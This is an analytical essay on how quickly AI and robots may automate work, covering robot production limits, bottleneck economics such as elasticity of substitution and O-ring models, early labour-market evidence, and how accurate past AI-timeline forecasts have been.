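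Waymo took six years to expand from one metropolitan area to 14 cities, and driving is mostly navigation, which is easier for robots than handling objects. A robot that can wire one house may therefore appear long before robots can wire most houses. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, says that technologies such as electrification and container shipping each took over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. But driving is unusually dangerous. A laundry robot's mistake might only ruin a towel, so its developer can release it much earlier and learn from its failures.

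### What forecasters expect from robots

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI but forecasts it separately. The panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That would require the share to double about once a year. Waymo's California rides grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026, though it also opened in many other cities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland cites regulation and physical barriers as reasons for slower growth.

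The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes forecasts for 2030 from AI experts and superforecasters. In its rapid-progress scenario, robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. AI experts gave an average probability of 62% to either this scenario or a moderate-progress one, and superforecasters gave 55%. Their average probabilities for the rapid scenario alone were therefore no higher than these figures.

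In an older survey, 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan predicted that robots would do 39% of domestic chores by 2033, according to the BBC's *Robots to do 39% of domestic chores by 2033, say experts*. They thought grocery shopping would be the easiest chore to automate and caring for the young or old the hardest. People can already order groceries online, so part of the prediction could come true without robots becoming more dexterous.

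### Could automated researchers close the gap?

If AI takes over AI research in the next few years, it could work on most of the causes of the lag. It might find ways for robots to learn from fewer demonstrations, build better simulators, or write software that makes up for crude hardware. Human researchers have already made some progress. Physical Intelligence's robots do precise work with simple grippers, and the company needed under nine hours of data for most of its difficult challenges.

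Testing is harder to speed up. According to *X2Real* (2026), each real trial requires a free robot and often someone to set up the scene, watch for danger, judge the result and reset everything. Simulations avoid this but still differ from reality in how things look and move.

How much testing slows progress depends on how rare and serious the failures are. To be confident that a robot fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes five minutes, 100 robots could finish in two and a half hours. But to show from deaths alone that a new driving system is no more dangerous than human drivers, a company would need about 250 million miles of driving without a death, nearly as many miles as Waymo has analysed in total. A brilliant AI researcher could do little to shorten this testing except add cars or persuade regulators to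 accept indirect evidence, such as simulated crashes.

Manufacturers also have to build the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that they built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The paper considers a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Manufacturers also make only enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The paper concludes that in this scenario, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

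A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does about as much as one full-time worker. Even building ten million of these robots a year would add the equivalent of only about ten million workers a year, while billions of people do physical work. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots building more robots, or superintelligent AI running the expansion, could speed this up. Both would help less at first, when there are few capable robots and the new factories are still being built.

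These limits affect employment more than general automation of labour, which requires only that machines *could* do the work at a competitive cost. A few thousand robots would be enough to show that machines can do the work. But while robots are scarce, buyers will bid up their price, and a robot that can wire a house won't compete with an electrician if a car factory will pay ten times as much for it. Someone who expects automated AI research by 2028 could reasonably expect very capable robots around 2030, but should allow several more years before they are cheap enough to compete with most manual workers.

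## How much can a few tasks that AI cannot do hold back?

If capable robots arrive several years after AI has mastered desk work, machines will do part of the economy's work at almost no cost during those years, while people do the rest. An architecture firm would be in the same position if its software did everything except the site visits. The remaining human work would limit the gains from automation, but economists disagree about how much.

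### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a building design takes 100 hours of work, and AI learns to do 80 of them instantly and at no cost. People still have to do the other 20 hours, so 100 hours of human work now produce five designs instead of one. In general, if a share s of working time has to stay human and the rest becomes free, output per human hour can grow by a factor of at most 1/s. This limit is 5 if 20% of the time stays human, 20 if 5% does and 100 if 1% does.

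A bottleneck can limit output without protecting jobs. The calculation doesn't show whether clients want five times as many designs. If they want the same number as before, practices need only a fifth of the working hours, and most architects have to find other work.

### When tasks can replace one another

The limit of 1/s assumes that the mixture of tasks is fixed, but people can often change it. If AI makes video consultations with a doctor free, patients may make fewer visits in person. This kind of substitution isn't always possible. Free films, for example, don't reduce the need for roofs.

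Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio between two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The standard formula for total output Y is

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and aᵢ reflects its importance. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. When AI makes the supply of some task unlimited, that task's term therefore shrinks to zero, and the other terms keep output finite.

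Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output grows when some tasks become free. If the remaining tasks account for a share s of costs and everyone stays in their old job, output grows by a factor of (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)). If the workers AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ), at least in a simple economy where people start out doing every task and are equally good at all of them. The table applies both formulas to such an economy.

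| σ | 20% stays human, nobody moves | 20% stays human, workers move | 1% stays human, nobody moves | 1% stays human, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mixture) | No gain | 5 times | No gain | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The 1/s rule assumes that tasks are combined in fixed proportions and that workers move to the tasks AI cannot do. Small changes in σ, which measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others, have huge effects on how much the remaining tasks hold back output. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where most work is free.

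Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If businesses could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, they would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of between 0.3 and 0.7 for how easily capital replaces labour, which they treat as an upper bound on σ.

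With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, since software is only about 2% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that cognitive labour now earns a third of GDP and that AI does all of it for free. The formula gives 1.5^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19, a gain of 19%, though their draft prints 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises a calculation in which Charles Jones also gets 19%, but with AI replacing half of all inputs. By the same formula, a 19% gain would then imply a lower σ, about 0.2.

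These low figures depend on the strange assumption that the office workers whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive there as the present workers, the labour in those jobs would double and GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Not every accountant can become an electrician, so the actual gain would probably be somewhere in between, but many people would move over a decade or two.

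Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* reaches a very different answer, arguing that remote work can replace other work fairly easily. It calculates that fully automating remote work would at least double the economy and might increase it more than tenfold. But today's estimates of how easily one kind of work replaces the other (the elasticity of substitution) describe modest changes. A company may easily replace some in-person meetings with video calls, but this doesn't show that it could replace its warehouse with a thousand times as many calls.

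### O-rings and jobs

The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such weak links in 1993 and named it after the rubber O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 these seals turned brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded although its other parts worked. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of each task to get the quality of the whole project. If a project has ten tasks and each goes well 90% of the time, the project succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If AI makes nine of the tasks perfect, the success rate rises to 90%, and only improving the tenth task can raise it further.

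The tenth task has also become more valuable. Perfecting it would have added four percentage points to the success rate before AI took over the others, and now it would add ten. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks can spend more time on the rest. Suppose an architect divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If AI takes over one task, she can give the other three 13.3 hours each, which makes their combined quality about 2.4 times as high. The AI is therefore worth using even if its work is only 42% as good as what she did in ten hours. For a second task, it has to be 59% as good. To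 take over her last task, it would have to be four times as good, because she could spend the whole week on that task. This leaves aside what the practice would save on her salary, but it shows why people may keep the last task long after AI could do it adequately.

Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes for this reason. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, so a long period with little visible change could end abruptly even if AI improves smoothly. Exposure scores miss these effects because they add up tasks as if each were separate, so they overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

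The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several adjacent steps as one chain. If AI is good at three steps out of six and these alternate with human ones, someone has to hand the work over and take it back for each of the three, but only once if they are adjacent. It can even make sense to give AI a step that people do better, to keep the chain unbroken. The paper also finds in existing data that AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones.

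Radiology, the job that Hinton misjudged, is the best-known example of weak links. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are so scarce that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of over a month. In slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggests that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wages, as with radiologists, while automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects for Uber drivers. But demand for radiologists is also rising because an ageing population needs more scans. Where demand is flat, automating 75% of a job's tasks could leave a few well-paid specialists and many people without work.

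### Slow growth, then very fast growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones thinks AI could break this pattern but that weak links will delay the largest gains. He points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this delay in a model where automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model is no longer usable.

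That explosion happens only if machines eventually do everything. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, the formula for workers who don't move implies that perfecting the other 95% raises output about 3.6 times. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5% a year. But in the simulation based on American business as a whole, the paths with and without permanently human tasks look the same for 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades might therefore be little help in predicting whether machines will ever do the last tasks.

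Neither simulation includes a sudden jump, such as AI taking over all white-collar work by 2028, which Lifland and colleagues think may happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones expects automation too late, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Much of this disagreement is therefore about when the last tasks, especially physical ones, will be automated. Jones and his critics could accept the same formula and still differ by decades on when fast growth will come.

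### Work the economy can grow without

A task that stays human forever does not necessarily hold back growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck only if continued growth in output requires that work to expand without limit or become infinitely valuable. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He lists energy, food, shelter and science as possible bottlenecks, and hospitality, crafts, design and the courts as possible supplementary work. An architect's work could belong to either group because it involves both shelter and design.

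Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power and machines to control. If only people did some essential work, the economy would become increasingly unbalanced as computing power grew, so machines eventually do at least part of every kind of essential, or "bottleneck", work. Some supplementary work may stay human because it isn't worth the computing power.

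Wages then depend on the cost of replacing a person. If the computing needed to do an hour of an architect's work costs $30, that is about the most she can earn per hour. Total wages still end up higher than before AI, because workers could always form an economy without AI and earn what they used to. Restrepo concedes that this reasoning fails if workers would have to compete with AI for land or energy. Since computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

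Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do everything, so it is not evidence that AI will. It does help in judging proposed exceptions, because the effect on the economy might be small even if judges and potters stayed human forever.

### When customers want a person

Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it, a view held by Andrew Mayne, a writer who used to work at OpenAI. This view is most convincing where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Chess programs have been far better than any human for about two decades, but people still watch human champions play each other.

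Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where the result matters most, but much less so for sport or live music. Restrepo expects that people may continue to do the work in hospitality and live performance.

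It is hard to say how many jobs this preference could support. As other things become cheap, people can spend more of their income on human service, so what is now a small share of all work could become a large one. But a diner who would pay 10% extra for a human waiter may not pay three times the price. And patients who want to talk to a human nurse don't care who fills in the insurance forms, so the preference may protect only part of a job.

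### When people have to check everything

Even if AI could do every task, someone might have to check the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on growth. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. This gives four kinds of work:

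| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does it safely | AI does it, with hidden risks |
| **Hard to automate** | People do it, and others can judge the result | People do it, relying on knowledge they can't explain |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that uses unchecked AI keeps the savings, while other people may bear much of the damage when something goes wrong. The researchers also expect the number of people who can check AI's work to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates their tasks may have nobody to replace its senior staff when they retire.

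In the basic arithmetic, output rises much less if people have to check AI's work. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time that the work itself used to take. If 20% of the work stays human, people spend 28 hours on each 100-hour design (20 plus a tenth of 80), so output rises to 3.6 times its old level instead of five times. If only 1% stays human, they spend 10.9 hours, and output rises to about nine times its old level instead of 100 times. As AI does more of the work, checking makes up a larger share of what people still do.

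The argument depends on people having to do the checking themselves. They largely don't have to for mathematical proofs, because proof checkers such as Lean can do it. Managers rely on samples and a good record to judge experienced employees' work, and could come to treat AI the same way. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check, but that objection would weaken if AI got better at judging work.

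### What has happened to programmers

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI already writes so much of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra code was no worse than before. But developers can raise the number of changes by splitting their work into smaller ones, so useful output may have risen by less.

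Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

This roughly fits the bottleneck arithmetic. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work behind each one. Even if coding took no time, releases would then rise by only 56% until AI also took over some of the testing, planning and reviewing. The calculation is crude, because it uses the top of the range (180%) and treats a rise in activity as a rise in speed. Judging by the download figure, demand for new software may be another limit, and better AI may not remove it.

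### What has happened to jobs

American employment figures show no sign of mass job losses. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. Employers had added an average of 58,000 jobs a month over six months, which Berger considers enough to reduce unemployment slightly when the labour force is growing so slowly. These totals can't show whether AI has displaced people who then found other work.

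Young workers may be an exception. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracked payroll data from 25,000 firms from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to April 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 3.8% a year (about 12% in total) in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year (about 7% in total) in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

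Weak links could explain the difference between age groups. Firms often give juniors the self-contained tasks that AI does well, while senior staff deal with clients and take responsibility for mistakes. In August, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that one in five American workers said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists other studies, with mixed results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, which is evidence that AI caused the drop. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. So AI has probably hurt some young workers, but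 nobody has shown how many. The Lab's data end in April, before the release of the models that made the largest gains on freelance projects.

The labour market may also be calm because firms are slow to adopt AI. Telephone exchanges are an extreme case of slow adoption. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, when operators connected every call by hand. AT&T, whose workforce was once more than half telephone operators, began to automate their work only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that nearly every other activity in the company depended on how operators worked, so AT&T had to change much of the business along with the switchboards. AI can help firms adopt it, so a delay that long seems unlikely for office work. Still, a calm labour market today is weak evidence about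 AI's current abilities and even weaker evidence about what it will do in the future.

### Why the last gaps are worth closing

Because a few remaining human tasks can limit output so much, automating them is valuable. Reducing the human share of a job from 100% to 99% raises output per human hour by about 1%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% doubles it. Automating the last few tasks in an occupation may therefore be worth more to an AI developer than automating all the earlier ones. Until then, the people who still do those tasks may earn very high wages, but in Restrepo's model, they could suddenly lose much of this income once AI can do the work.

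High rewards attract money and researchers, but don't guarantee a solution. Developers already have strong reasons to want AI that learns on the job, and they still don't have a good method. If the law lets only people seal drawings, high rewards can fund lobbying to change it but can't do much else. But if the obstacle is mainly effort or cost, a gap that has lasted for years may close soon after it becomes the only one left. When a design takes 100 hours, halving 20 hours of site visits saves a practice 10% of its time. Once AI does the other 80 hours of work, the same improvement saves half of the remaining time, so a practice that had never considered an inspection drone has a good reason to buy one.

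## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do all human work. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

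A response rate of 15% still leaves room for bias. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, but people in this group were somewhat less likely to take part. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. In 2022, researchers' dates had been 2060 and 2164, so their forecasts moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In the six years before that, the HLMI date had moved by only one year.

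Forecasts for particular tasks barely changed. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date for a 50% chance moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Forecasters already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move earlier. Even so, the 13-year shift in the date for AI doing *every* task looks more like a change of mood than the result of many changed opinions about particular tasks.

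AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's full title sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". These opinions are also two years old now. Respondents gave them three months before METR introduced its time horizon measure, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour.

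### Two questions, 69 years apart

FAOL should logically come no later than HLMI, but researchers put it 69 years later. The order of the questions may have contributed to this gap, as may the misreadings about adoption and physical work discussed in the first section. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

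The jobs they named suggest that they were not mainly thinking of physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. In hindsight, computing was a poor choice, because AI has since advanced furthest there. Perhaps AI researchers see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's.

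The form of the question also made a large difference. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to name the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half to give the probability for a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023:

| Milestone | Median answer when asked for the time until a 50% chance | Median answer when asked for a probability |
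|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

Researchers gave even odds of HLMI within 20 years or within 40, depending on whether the survey asked them for a number of years or a probability. Nobody knows which form of the question gets more accurate answers, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

Adamczewski thinks HLMI and FAOL are two ways of asking the same question, so he pools the answers. He also takes the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, which keeps extreme answers from skewing the result. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

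He pools the two results because people otherwise choose the date they like. Of seven papers that cited either result, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) also based its headline date on HLMI alone, and admitted that leaving out the FAOL answers was biased.

Researchers are so divided on full automation of labour that their answers for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near certainty. The 2073 forecast is a compromise between these two sets of answers, and few respondents would recognise it as their own view. The spread of answers is more informative than that date. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of researchers give full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter give it more than 60%.

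### The expert panel's 2050

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a narrower question, which was whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms very good professionals at desk work and costs no more than five times as much. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, also gave 80%, and their median date is 2047.

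It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the experts' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40%. The same method gives about 20% by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s, and 60% by 2065.

These figures are rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of it coming by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 10% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 8% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians works well if the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest.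 That seems likely, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

The panel's forecast is partly a prediction of how the panel itself will judge whether the test has been met. Its members might take years to agree that it has, or a majority might declare success while AI still can't do the work of a few occupations. The definition also leaves out physical work, so general automation of labour should come later still.

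In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, about a decade before the panel's experts reach 50% for AGI. This is puzzling because HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people, so it should be much harder to reach than the panel's AGI. The researchers also answered before two and a half years of rapid progress. Some of the difference must come from who answered and how the questions were worded.

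### Forecasts from elsewhere

Other methods give earlier dates than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models that extrapolate the growth of computing power have central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Both kinds of forecast have moved earlier in recent years, as the surveys have.

Forecasters who frequently publish dates have switched more than once between moving them earlier and moving them later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects successive forecasts from people such as Dario Amodei, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several, including Amodei and Kokotajlo, then moved them later in 2025, and everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

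FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If a forecaster expects next month's models to shorten her timeline, she already has a reason to shorten it. These swings suggest that some forecasters give the latest releases too much weight, though the forecasts collected here use definitions that match only loosely.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people how much of their present job AI could do by 2030. More than half of the staff at Anthropic, an AI company, answered 80% or more, compared with 5% of American workers.

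Anthropic's staff may be too optimistic about their own product, but both groups could be right because they are describing different jobs. AI could do 80% of a programmer's work by 2030 without doing 80% of a cleaner's. The staff also get more out of AI already. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of American adults told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

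### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd writes about AI and joined the expert panel in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too. The table combines his figures with the panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
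|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (panel's experts) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
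| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | Around 2054 | Autumn 2026 |

On both tests, Todd's forecasts were too low even though he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The time-horizon forecast went out of date even faster. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. METR published the figure of just over three hours on 8 May, while people were still answering.

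The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the forecast for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Mathematicians used AI to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, 28 years before the forecast date. In 2023 the combined forecast for a similar milestone had been 27 years, or about 2050, so researchers had not become more optimistic about mathematics between the surveys. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

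He gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also took low scores to mean that a model was far from succeeding. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, and a model that scores 2% is fewer than five doublings from 50%.

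Anyone who made these mistakes would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. The six misses in the table are therefore not independent evidence that forecasters are too cautious, and may largely reflect one mistake about how fast AI would improve after 2024.

Some forecasters expected progress sooner than it came. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months. Progress was also slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

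A forecaster can also overcorrect. Cotra originally forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure was measured on different tasks, but it is well within her original range, so her original forecast looks better so far.

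The tournament with the longest follow-up began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, and it could score 38 of the tournament's questions by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

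Since then, the superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have. In Todd's review they gave some of the latest dates for AGI, but in the panel's most recent survey they expect it three years earlier than the experts do.

### What forecasters got right

Some forecasts of test scores have been good. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. On FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Todd, one of the panel's optimists, expected a score below 40% even by the end of 2026. Progress on FrontierMath was evidently predictable at least a year ahead, but most of the panel didn't predict it.

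Earlier AI researchers forecast well over a longer period. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with events and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". Forecasters may therefore have begun to underestimate AI only when progress recently accelerated, and they could start to overestimate it if progress slows.

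Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They deserve only modest credit for this, because next year's economy nearly always resembles this year's. But their record shows that people can badly underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its effects on the economy.

An older forecasting tournament had a similar pattern. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. One difference is that recent forecasts have been too low on AI companies' revenue and on how much people use AI at work. They were right only about economy-wide totals, where a few bottleneck tasks can hide much progress.

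### Will the dates for full automation be wrong too?

Correcting the long-range forecasts by the size of the short-range errors would bring AGI much closer, but the correction may not be reliable. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. They reached 94% in about a year, so progress was four or five times as fast as he had expected. If the panel's experts were wrong by the same factor, the 24 years from now to 2050 would become five or six, and AGI would arrive in the early 2030s.

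This correction is too simple, because the date for automating *all* work depends on whatever takes longest. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master nine kinds of work by 2035 and a tenth, wiring houses, by 2055. If AI masters the first nine in 2028, her forecast for those was seven years too late, but her 2055 date for all ten could still be right.

Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2050, three years after HLMI, the point at which machines should by definition be able to do every task. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new home by about 2040. AI has already solved such a mathematics problem, while wiring a house is still far beyond any robot. The researchers were badly wrong about which work is hard for machines, but AI's early success at one supposedly late task is weak evidence about when it will manage the last one.

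Benchmarks are also a biased sample of work because their results are easy to check, which makes them easy to train on. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research grew slowly, which suggests that test scores can be well ahead of performance on ordinary work. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that clients had paid for, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year. Faster progress in mathematics and programming could also lead to earlier automation of other work if it helps AI to automate AI research.

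Past forecasts can't establish how much of the error carries over to the panel's. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well anyone's probabilities match events. Most of the forecasts scored here looked no more than three years ahead, while the panel's looked decades ahead. At that range, the best-known failed forecasts, such as Herbert Simon's, put advances too early. The record is a reason to put AGI earlier than the panel does, especially for work that is easy to check, but it gives no reliable figure for how much earlier and contains almost no evidence about physical work.

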